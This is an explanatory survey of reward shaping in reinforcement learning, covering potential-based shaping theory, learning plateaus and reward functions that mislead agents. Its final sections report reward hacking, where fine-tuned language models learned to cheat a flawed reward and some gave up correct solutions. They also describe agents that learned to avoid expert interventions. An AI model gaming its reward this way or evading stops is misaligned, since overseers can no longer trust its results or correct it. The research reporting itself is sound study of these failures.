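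Their simplest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 is right in the first situation and action 2 in the second. The policy has a separate parameter for each situation and a shared one that favours the same action in both. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of answering correctly, and f(J) = J(1 − J), the exact learning speeds are

dJ₁/dt = 2f(J₁)² − f(J₁)f(J₂)

dJ₂/dt = 2f(J₂)² − f(J₁)f(J₂)

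Suppose the agent's performance is J₁ = 0.5 in the first situation and J₂ = 0.1 in the second. J₁ rises at a rate of 0.10, while J₂ falls at a rate of 0.006. By the time the agent has mastered the first situation, it may be worse at the second than when it started. If J₁ reaches 0.99 and J₂ drops to 0.01, total performance improves about 640 times more slowly than when both are 0.5.

Both effects are necessary for the plateaus in this example. The plateaus disappeared when the agent learned from correct answers instead of rewards, even though the situations still interfered with each other. They also disappeared when the agent collected data with random actions. Without a shared parameter, the situations did not interfere and so did not pull the agent toward a plateau.

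With eight skills, the agent typically learned about three before its first plateau and then learned the others one by one, with plateaus that grew exponentially longer. It had been getting worse at the later skills throughout, so it started learning them from a very low success rate. In longer tasks, the imbalance can be stronger because the agent may also spend more time in places where it already does well. However, Schaul and colleagues note that many deep reinforcement-learning agents don't show these plateaus, perhaps because one skill helps with another or because common training techniques reduce the interference.

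Osband found a related imbalance when training a network to recognise digits from rewards. Ordinary policy gradient multiplies the supervised-learning update for each image by the probability that the network already gets it right. The gated method closed about half the performance gap with supervised learning. But without a baseline, its gate on correct answers lies between ½ and 1 at T = 1, so it can reduce the imbalance between two images by no more than half.

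### Easy and hard problems in language-model training

Recent work has found similar interference in language models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 256 hard problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts at each. They then added 256 easier problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but soon levelled off below what it reached when trained on the hard problems alone.

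A smaller test paired one hard problem with one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. A related easy problem did less harm, although the paper is inconsistent about whether it helped slightly or still slowed learning. The two easy problems were equally difficult for the original model, so difficulty alone can't explain the difference. An entropy bonus didn't help with the hard problems and made the model's output increasingly random. Giving the model the opening of a human-written solution to some copies of each hard problem did help. The model could then earn rewards on those copies and apply what it learned to the original versions.

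*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also reports that training on some problems can reduce performance on others, and that learning concentrates on problems the model already solves often. Its remedy is to train only on problems with low success rates.

Easy problems can still be useful if the difficulty increases gradually. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses tasks that differ only in the number of reasoning steps. Progress on easier tasks helps the model begin slightly harder ones when the tasks cover a smooth range of difficulty, but if there are large gaps, learning stalls for long periods and then jumps. Qu and colleagues' mixture had such a gap, between problems the model solved about a third of the time and problems it had never solved.

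## Potential-based shaping: what the theorem guarantees and what it leaves open

Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards for progress, but these can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving every state a score and basing the extra reward only on changes in the score. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that these extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, however the designer chooses the scores. They still affect learning, and with badly chosen scores the agent may not find the best policy in any realistic amount of training.

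### The theorem and its proof

The designer chooses a potential function Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem holds that a policy is optimal with the extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. To see why, add up the extra rewards over T steps, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

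In the sum of discounted shaping rewards, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes every return by −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it doesn't choose its starting state. All policies therefore keep their ranking, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

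Suppose three states, A, B and C, form a loop and have potentials of 0, 1 and 2. The table compares potential-based rewards at γ = 0.9 with a simpler scheme that gives a reward of 1 for each step to a higher potential and no penalty for returning from C to A.

| Move | Reward for progress only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 1 | 0.9 |
| B → C | 1 | 0.8 |
| C → A | 0 | −2 |
| One lap from A, discounted | 1.9 | 0 |

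Under the simpler scheme, an agent that circles forever collects about 7, which may be more than it would get for finishing the task. Under the potential-based scheme, the step from C back to A cancels everything the agent gained going from A to C. A lap that starts at B gives a total shaping reward of −0.271, but this doesn't discourage circling, because over an endless run from B the shaping rewards add up to −1 whether the agent circles, stays put or goes elsewhere.

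Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state and that this state has zero potential, as Klassen (2016) states in lecture slides on the 1999 paper.

Starting the same sum from any later state shows that shaping lowers Q(s, a) and V(s) by the same amount, Φ(s), so the advantage doesn't change. In the corridor with a coin, the exact advantage of a first step left stays at +0.019 under any potential that is zero at both ends, so a policy gradient computed from exact advantages would still move the policy toward the coin. Shaping also can't repair a training objective that favours the wrong policy. If always choosing λ = 1 has the highest discounted return in OneMax, it still does after shaping. Shaping can only help by changing what the agent estimates and which actions it tries.

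### Is any other extra reward safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about the original rewards or where each action leads, only a potential-based F is certain to preserve the best policies. For any other F, there is some environment in which adding it makes a different policy best.

That environment may not be the designer's. Suppose a game deals a red or black card every round, forever, and the agent's actions never affect the colours. A bonus for red cards isn't potential-based, because no later penalty cancels it, but every policy collects the same bonus on average, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by ten also preserves the ranking. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the amount added depends on the original rewards, while the theorem concerns a single F that stays fixed whatever the original rewards are.

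*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) narrows the gap between these cases by considering a designer who knows that some moves are impossible, for instance because a wall is in the way. In endless tasks with discounting, the potential-based form is still the only safe one, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. The card game meets this condition if the agent has at least two actions, because either colour can follow any of them. The bonus for red cards is safe there only because the designer also knows that every action gives the same odds of each colour.

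### A head start for the value estimates

For Q-learning with a table, shaping has the same effect as a different set of starting estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents. The first receives shaping rewards and starts from estimates Q₀(s, a). The second receives no shaping rewards and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If Q stands for the first agent's current estimates, the two agents compute these errors after the same step:

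First agent: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Second agent: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both agents then make the same corrections, and the second agent's estimates stay Φ(s) above the first's. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect how greedy, ε-greedy or softmax agents choose, which depends only on the differences between the estimates for the actions.

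A good potential therefore leads the agent toward promising states before it has found any reward, which is what an agent in the empty corridor needs. A poor potential can slow the search. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, optimistic estimates keep the growth polynomial.

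In theory, the best potential is the optimal value of each state. In Murphy's row of three cells, with a goal worth 1 and γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these as potentials, every step toward the goal earns 0. A step back from the middle cell earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 ≈ −0.17, so the agent can recognise the mistake at once, even if it has never reached the goal.

Even the optimal values can fail as a potential if the agent's starting estimates don't suit them. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a Q-learning agent this potential on a 25 × 25 grid. The agent soon learned the way to the goal when all its estimates started at 0, but failed to learn it within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

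The difference comes from the first update in a new state, which raises an action's estimate only if r + F is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. With γ = 0.95 and an initial value Q₀ of −1, this threshold is −0.05, so a wrong move with r + F = −0.01 ends up with a higher estimate than the untried moves, and the agent repeats it. With an initial value of 1, the threshold is 0.05, and the first update lowers the estimates of even the right moves. An initial value very close to zero worked best. The paper gives this value as 0.01, though its reasoning implies a number slightly below zero.

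PPO has no table of starting estimates, but its critic also predicts returns. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows that shaping drops out of PPO's advantage estimates once the critic's predictions have shifted by exactly −Φ(s). While the critic still predicts zero everywhere, each shaping reward produces a prediction error that changes the policy. Shaping should therefore guide the policy most strongly early in training, before the critic has adjusted to it.

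### The last state of an episode

When an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero, and it depends on where and when the agent finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows the consequence with two one-step paths from the same state. The starting state has a potential of 0, and the table uses γ = 0.9.

| Ending | Task reward | Potential | Shaped reward if the ending keeps its potential | Shaped reward if the potential is zero |
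|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

If the endings keep their potentials and γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), the agent should choose the first ending, which is worthless. Setting both final potentials to zero removes the problem, because the shaping rewards in every episode then add up to −Φ(s₀).

The potentials in this example are absurd, but small, equal potentials can cause the same problem when the paths differ in length. Suppose both ends of the corridor have a potential of 0.1. The coin is 2 steps away, so its path gains 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081, while the door is 20 steps away, so its path gains 0.9²⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 0.012. These gains raise the coin's return from 0.090 to 0.171 and the door's from 0.135 to 0.147, which makes the coin the better choice. Shaping also subtracts Φ(s₀) from both returns, but this doesn't change their order.

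Time limits are harder because the right choice of potential depends on the algorithm. Grześ requires a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This makes sense if the algorithm counts nothing after the limit, because a nonzero potential there would give the agent a bonus for being in a high-potential state when time runs out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at a time limit, because their agent's training treats a time-out as an interruption and adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

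### How a constant can stop learning

Adding a constant k to the potential of every state except the last changes the final reward by −k and every earlier reward by −(1 − γ)k. Over a complete episode, the discounted changes add up to −k however long the episode is, so unlike adding a constant to every reward, this doesn't favour shorter or longer episodes.

The constant can still determine whether the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025) based a potential on the distance to the goal in a grid without obstacles, so the shaping favored moves toward the goal from every cell. They gave a reward of 1 at the goal and tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, each with several constants. For each starting estimate, Q-learning found the best route within 250,000 steps only with the matching constant. With the other constants, the agents didn't improve in that time.

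A second version of the task gave a reward of −1 for every step. To cancel this penalty on ordinary steps at γ = 0.95, the designer has to lower the potentials by 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and the final step then gives about 20 extra reward. The researchers set the potential to zero at time-outs as well as at the goal, so running out of time gave about as much reward as reaching the goal. The agent learned very quickly in some runs, but in others it kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

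The constant also mattered for DQN. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, shaping sped up learning when the constant lowered the ordinary rewards or left them unchanged, but performance stayed near zero when the constant raised them. On Mountain Car, where the agent receives -1 per step, only two of the constants tested led to reliable success, and the better one cancelled the step penalty.

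A potential that changes smoothly has a further weakness, because the discount can reverse the sign of a small reward. At γ = 0.99, an agent in a state with a potential of 0.5 has to raise it by more than about 0.005 in one step to earn a reward. If it raises it by less, it receives a penalty. With negative potentials, a small step in the wrong direction earns a bonus. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by using potentials that grow exponentially as the agent gets closer to the goal.

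### Stuck in front of a wall

Distance to the goal is the most natural potential for navigation, and straight-line distance is easy to compute. Suppose the goal is two cells ahead, behind a wall whose only opening is several cells to the side. If the potential Φ is minus the distance and γ = 0.99, an agent that bumps into the wall and stays in place earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02. A step sideways increases the distance to about 2.24 and earns about −0.21.

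Over a whole run, the shaping rewards add up to 2 whether the agent takes the detour and reaches the goal or stands at the wall forever, so the task reward still makes the detour the best choice. But an agent that has never reached the goal can learn only from the immediate rewards, which favour staying at the wall.

Agents had stalled like this in earlier studies. In one, drones flying at 9 metres per second never succeeded when their reward used the straight-line distance, but succeeded in 43.75% of flights when it used the length of the shortest open path. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that most of these studies didn't use the exact potential-based form, so the failures could have come from the form of the reward as well as the choice of distance.

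### The November 2026 navigation study

To separate the two, they trained PPO agents on a pair of 9 × 9 grids that differed only in the obstacle between the start and the goal. The obstacle was either a wall or a line of lava, each with a single opening, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. Each episode had a new map and lasted at most 324 steps. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around them.

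Some agents received only the reward for reaching the goal. Others also received shaping rewards based on either the straight-line distance or the shortest open path. The researchers preregistered the main comparisons and trained 10 agents per condition for 3 million steps each. Including some further variants, there were 160 runs. The table gives the area under the success curve, which is 1 if an agent succeeds every time from the beginning of training and 0 if it never succeeds.

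| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest open path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential helped with both views. The evidence that it improved on no shaping was borderline for the larger view (p = 0.0499) and stronger for the smaller one (p = 0.007). The unshaped agents had mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening, and this potential led them through it. The straight-line potential made no clear difference.

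Unshaped agents already did well on the wall task, so shaping could improve little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential clearly slowed learning, reducing the score by 0.12 (p = 0.002). Seven of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential did well there, but the other three never learned the task and moved in loops until time ran out.

Shaping also caused more deaths early in training. With the larger view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. The terminal-state rule explains the increase. The potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so ending an episode in lava raised the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earned about 0.12. Dying and reaching the goal bring the same total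 shaping reward over a whole episode, so lava is never the best choice, but the agent has to enter lava to learn this.

The loops are harder to explain. With negative potentials, an agent receives a small reward for every step it spends away from the goal, as at the wall. In the three failed runs, episodes that timed out collected between 2.51 and 2.77 in undiscounted reward, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for those that reached the goal. The researchers therefore added 1 to the potential, which turned the small reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still failed. The researchers suspect that the critic can't learn the shaped values from the agent's small view, because the potential depends on a map the agent never sees, or that PPO's rescaling of the rewards interferes, but they tested neither explanation.

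### Potentials from vision and language models

The shortest-path potential needs a complete map, which most tasks don't come with. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) instead used vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A fairly small model compared pairs of camera images of a simulated robot arm and chose the one closer to a goal described in words. A second network turned these choices into a score for each image. Müller and Kudenko used this score as the potential and kept it below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, worth 1, always remained attractive.

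They tested this on seven tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, using soft actor-critic and five runs per method. The model chose correctly between 48% and 75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always picking the first image. On the five tasks where the model did better than chance, the agents learned faster than with the sparse reward alone. On the button-pressing task, where only 59% of the choices were right, they also did better than agents trained with a human-designed dense reward. The benefit was slight on the other two tasks.

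The potential-based form mattered. When the researchers added a learned score directly to the reward, without taking differences, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks where the choices beat chance.

To control the quality of the choices, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that chose correctly a fixed share of the time. In 20 runs per setting on the door-opening task, 60% accuracy was enough for a gain. When most choices were wrong, the agents started out slower than agents trained with the sparse reward but eventually overtook them, even when every choice was wrong. A potential that points away from the door can't have guided the agents to it. Müller and Kudenko suggest that it made exploration more efficient in general, and some of the gain with correct choices may have come from the same effect.

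This potential also changed during training, as the second network learned. The proof still works if the potential can depend on time, as long as the agent pays back the same amount on leaving a state that it received on arriving there:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during learning. But shaping is then no longer equivalent to changing the agent's starting value estimates, and estimates learned under an old potential may be too high or too low for the new one. Müller and Kudenko recomputed all the stored rewards after each change, so the agent never trained on a mixture of old and new rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem how the speed of such changes relates to the learner's stability.

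The cancellation is easy to break by accident. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one. They argue that wrong scores cannot change the best policy, but their formula scores both states in a step against the old subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal, it receives γ times that subgoal's score, perhaps 1, and the next step subtracts only the new subgoal's score, perhaps 0. The agent keeps the difference, so a useless subgoal can become worth completing. In a test on 20 tasks, the language model's plans contained about five subgoals each that matched nothing in the reference plans. Using the new subgoal's score for the new state would restore the guarantee.

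The paper's numerical check also leaves a nonzero potential on the final state. The best policy stayed the same in the cases the researchers tried, but in the same example a final potential of −2 would make it better for the agent never to finish. The paper has no evidence on learning speed, because the researchers switched shaping off during training. They did so because two calls to the language model per step would have taken weeks on their hardware.

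### When shaping speeds learning and when it slows it

Shaping gives the clearest gains on tasks where unshaped agents rarely reach the reward and the potential leads along a route they can take. Examples are the lava task with the shortest-path potential and the robot tasks. Shaping also shortened learning in Ng and colleagues' own experiments, which used grids without walls. On those grids, counting rows and columns to the goal gives the true length of the shortest route.

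Even a perfect potential may add little when the agent has no difficulty finding rewards. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) describes PPO agents in a simulated market game whose known solution supplied the exact optimal values as potentials. On average, the shaped reward was then zero for the best action and negative for every other, which gave the agent more direct information about each action. Across five pairs of runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, so the experiment shows no reliable benefit. Shaping also made the rewards noisier, increasing their spread from step to step by about 75%, probably because random market movements changed the potential as well.

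Shaping also made results worse in one task in *RECREG*, a 2026 study of agents that must avoid unsafe states. On a small grid, automatically generated potentials made learning less stable, and one algorithm settled on an inferior policy. Another algorithm's policy collapsed to the safest behaviour, which earned no reward.

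## Shaping rewards that mislead

Most hand-written extra rewards don't have the potential-based form, so they may change which policy is best. Some agents have learned to collect the extra reward instead of doing the task.

### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

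On each lap, the bicycle earns rewards while it approaches the goal, about half the time, and receives no penalty while it moves away. If the reward were proportional to the distance gained, a circle of radius r would earn 2r for 2πr metres of riding. About 3.1 km of circling would then earn as much as the whole trip to the goal, whatever the radius, and the agent could keep circling to earn more. Some circles are also physically very stable on a bicycle, which probably made them easy to learn. An equal penalty for moving away from the goal would have cancelled the gain from each lap.

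OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a second case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners with only the game's score as its reward. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

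The agent also scored more than it could have by completing the course normally. Finishing the race was the worse policy under its reward function, so better exploration would not have led it to finish.

### When looping beats finishing

The discount factor decides whether a repeatable bonus is worth more than the goal. If a lap takes k steps and pays a bonus b on its last step, looping forever returns

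bγᵏ⁻¹(1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + …) = bγᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − γᵏ)

Finishing in n steps for a reward R returns γⁿ⁻¹R. Looping is therefore better when

b/R > γⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − γᵏ)

When the goal is one lap away (n = k), the condition for looping becomes γ > (1 − b/R)^(1/k). For a five-step lap and a bonus one-tenth the size of the goal reward, the threshold is about 0.979, so an agent with the common setting of γ = 0.99 should loop. As a rule of thumb, looping earns a higher discounted return than going to the goal once the effective horizon is longer than the time needed to collect bonuses that add up to the goal reward. In this example, that takes ten laps, or 50 steps, and the effective horizon at the threshold is 48 steps.

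A more distant goal adds a second threshold. If the goal is 20 steps away, finishing is better only for γ between about 0.925 and 0.960. Above that range, the repeated bonuses add up to more than the goal's reward. Below it, the goal's reward is discounted too heavily to count for much, as in the corridor. If the bonus is more than about 10.5% of the goal's reward, looping is better at every γ.

Raising γ solved the OneMax agents' problem, but it makes a loop like this more attractive. A bonus that the agent can collect only once per episode removes the loop, though it may still lead the agent to take a worse route.

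### When stopping beats trying

Penalties can cause the opposite problem by leading the agent to end an episode early. The agent receives no rewards or penalties after the episode ends, so it has a reason to end it whenever it expects the rest of the episode to be worth less than zero.

Suppose an agent is 20 steps from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99 and a penalty on every step. It can also crash on its first step, which ends the episode with no extra penalty. Crashing is the best policy if the penalty is above about 0.048 per step. With a smaller penalty of 0.01, reaching the goal returns 0.64 and crashing returns −0.01, so the reward function ranks the two policies correctly. But an agent that hasn't found the goal yet may wander for 200 steps and lose 0.87, so it can learn to crash before it ever finds the goal.

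If the penalty applies to particular actions, the agent can avoid it by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the inaction trap. When the only reward was a penalty for bad steps, task success fell to zero in every run, while all versions without a penalty kept making progress. The paper recommends keeping the reward for completing the task and adding a small credit for the behaviour the penalty is meant to encourage. It also warns against penalising unproductive steps, because the agent can avoid that penalty by taking no steps.

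A penalty can hurt an agent's performance even when it doesn't change which policy is best. *PGPO* (2026) tested a language-model agent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and changed the reward for a failed attempt from 0 to −10. Success fell from 90.2% to 50.5% on familiar tasks and from 84.8% to 39.4% on unfamiliar ones. Without discounting, the average reward rises with the success rate as long as failure earns less than success. The agent's goal was therefore much the same as before, which suggests that the penalty disrupted learning. By the researchers' measures, the penalty did help the agent tell failed attempts apart, as they had hoped.

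Ending an episode can act as a penalty when the agent expects to earn more by continuing. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop the agent when it was about to make a mistake. When the researchers treated each stop as the end of the episode, the agent learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. It avoided them even when the reward for doing so was set to zero, because a stop meant losing all the other rewards it could still have earned. The researchers fixed this by adding the estimated value of the next state to the training target, as many algorithms do when an episode reaches a time limit.

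Some algorithms for safe robots partially end an episode by multiplying the reward by 1 − δ, where δ is the estimated probability that the current step breaks a safety rule. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this also shrinks the penalties. If a robot gets 1 for its task and loses 3 for using too much power, its reward is −2. With δ = 0.5, the reward rises to −1, and if the step is certain to be unsafe, it rises to 0.

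The lunar study therefore makes every reward term zero or positive, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high power use. Breaking a safety rule can then only lower the reward. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, positive rewards on every step also give the agent an incentive to delay, which brings back the problem of loops.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Designers usually adjust a reward function until the agent does well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. A reward function tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and settings used during tuning.

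The researchers tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Task performance is the number of steps, out of 200 per episode, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number could take one of nine values, and the researchers removed reward functions that obviously favoured drinking forever, which left 5,196.

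They trained 10 Q-learning agents with each reward function at each of three discount factors, then ranked the reward functions by task performance over all of training. The rankings hardly agreed across discount factors. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, and 0.04 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that a reward function that beats another at γ = 0.99 also beats it at γ = 0.8 only about 54% of the time. Changing the learning rate had a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.11.

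A second test compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions. The correlation between PPO and A2C, a related policy-gradient method, was 0.25. Correlations for the other pairs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13.

Random differences between runs also lower these correlations, and the most striking cases partly reflect luck. One reward function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large gap. For the discount factor, the researchers reran the most extreme reward function 1,000 times at each setting, and it scored about 94,000 at γ = 0.8 and 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

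The adaptive reward shift in OneMax may be another example, since its formula came from experiments at γ = 0.99 and training with it went badly at γ = 1.

### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to train an agent on the same task. Each participant chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward.

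More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least one layout of the food and water. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward function that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

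The main cause of the invalid rewards was that participants ranked the states from worst to best and gave each a matching number. As they talked through their work during the session, 83% described doing this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the order looks reasonable. In the hardest layout, the food is nine steps from the water. Even if the agent is lucky and reaches the food before it gets thirsty, it earns about 2.7 on the way there and 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the way back. That averages about 0.13 per step, while staying at the water earns at least 0.17. The agent can collect the 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty again and again without doing the task,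 as with the targets in the boat race.

These results come from one small task, but the problem is probably wider. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward function. In the study that included the key-and-door tasks, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of each task and trained PPO agents on the code it wrote. In a second version, they trained an agent for 500 episodes, sent the results back to the model with a diagnosis, and asked for a better reward function, up to three times. The table shows success rates over the last 100 episodes, averaged over 10 runs.

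| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After feedback | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The model's first attempts at reward functions were unreliable. In a separate test on DoorKey, the researchers trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds, and the choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where agents sometimes succeeded without shaping rewards, the model's rewards made results worse.

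The researchers found two common faults. Some reward functions were based on a misreading of the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions. Others gave small rewards too often. One gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. With the researchers' γ of 0.99, this reward favours circling. A lap around the edge of a 3 × 3 block of cells takes eight steps forward and four turns, so circling forever returns about 1.3. If the goal is worth 1, even an agent standing beside it earns more by walking away, provided that enough of the episode remains.

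The diagnosis flagged agents that fit this pattern, with a mean reward above 0.5 but a success rate below 20%. It also flagged agents for which both numbers were below 0.1, a sign that the extra rewards might be too weak. Extra training doesn't explain the improvement, since unshaped agents trained for the same total number of episodes reached a success rate of only 4.7% on DoorKey.

Much of the benefit seems to come from warning the model about common mistakes, whether or not it has made them. When the model received only the success rate and mean reward as feedback, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised it to 87.6% and 70.7%, without any diagnosis of the particular run.

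In a stricter test, the first request included the same warnings and a full description of the environment. Haiku's first attempts on DoorKey then had a success rate of 79.2%, which feedback raised to 94.6%. On KeyCorridor, feedback lowered Haiku's success rate from 52.1% to 46.5%. With the larger Claude Opus 5, feedback raised the success rate from 91.1% to 99.9% on DoorKey and from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Generating two candidates and revising the better-looking code without a diagnosis worked about as well as feedback for the same number of requests and episodes.

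The diagnosis could also make a reward worse. On two simulated tasks, one with a running robot and one with a hopping robot, the environment never reports success, so a good agent looked the same as one that was exploiting its reward. The warning appeared in every round, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On one of these tasks, the agents averaged a final return of 525, compared with 882 for agents that trained just as long on the standard reward.

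### When reward rises and performance falls

A high reward with low success may also be a stage that a learning agent passes through. Stronger evidence comes from following both measures over time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) writes Ĵ for performance on the reward used in training and J for separately measured task performance, and looks for updates where

Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) and J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ)

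If discounting explains the OneMax results, those agents probably fit this pattern, with their discounted return rising as their runtime worsens. The test misses some failures, because an agent may exploit its reward from the start, or raise it without affecting performance on the task. The difference Ĵ − J is harder to interpret, because it changes if the designer rescales the reward or adds a constant to it.

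*Countdown-Code* (2026) deliberately created the pattern by training language models on a reward they could earn without solving the problem. A second reward, used only for evaluation, measured whether the solution was correct.

Six of the eight original models didn't exploit the flaw and got better at the actual task. But after supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn from examples, the models learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, even though they started it with almost no cheating. Two ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Some models turned to cheating after their real performance had levelled off, and others gave up correct solutions they had already been producing.

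The same flawed reward therefore improved some models and made others worse. For the models that got worse, cheating always earned more reward, but they had to discover how to cheat first. This is the reverse of the usual exploration problem, because the agent does better at the task as long as it fails to find the policy with the highest reward.

### When dense rewards help

Wang and colleagues' hand-written rewards also had no potential-based guarantee, but they helped on DoorKey, KeyCorridor and UnlockPickup, where agents trained without shaping rarely succeeded. On FourRooms, where agents trained without shaping already reached the goal in 27% of episodes, the hand-written rewards lowered success to 18%.

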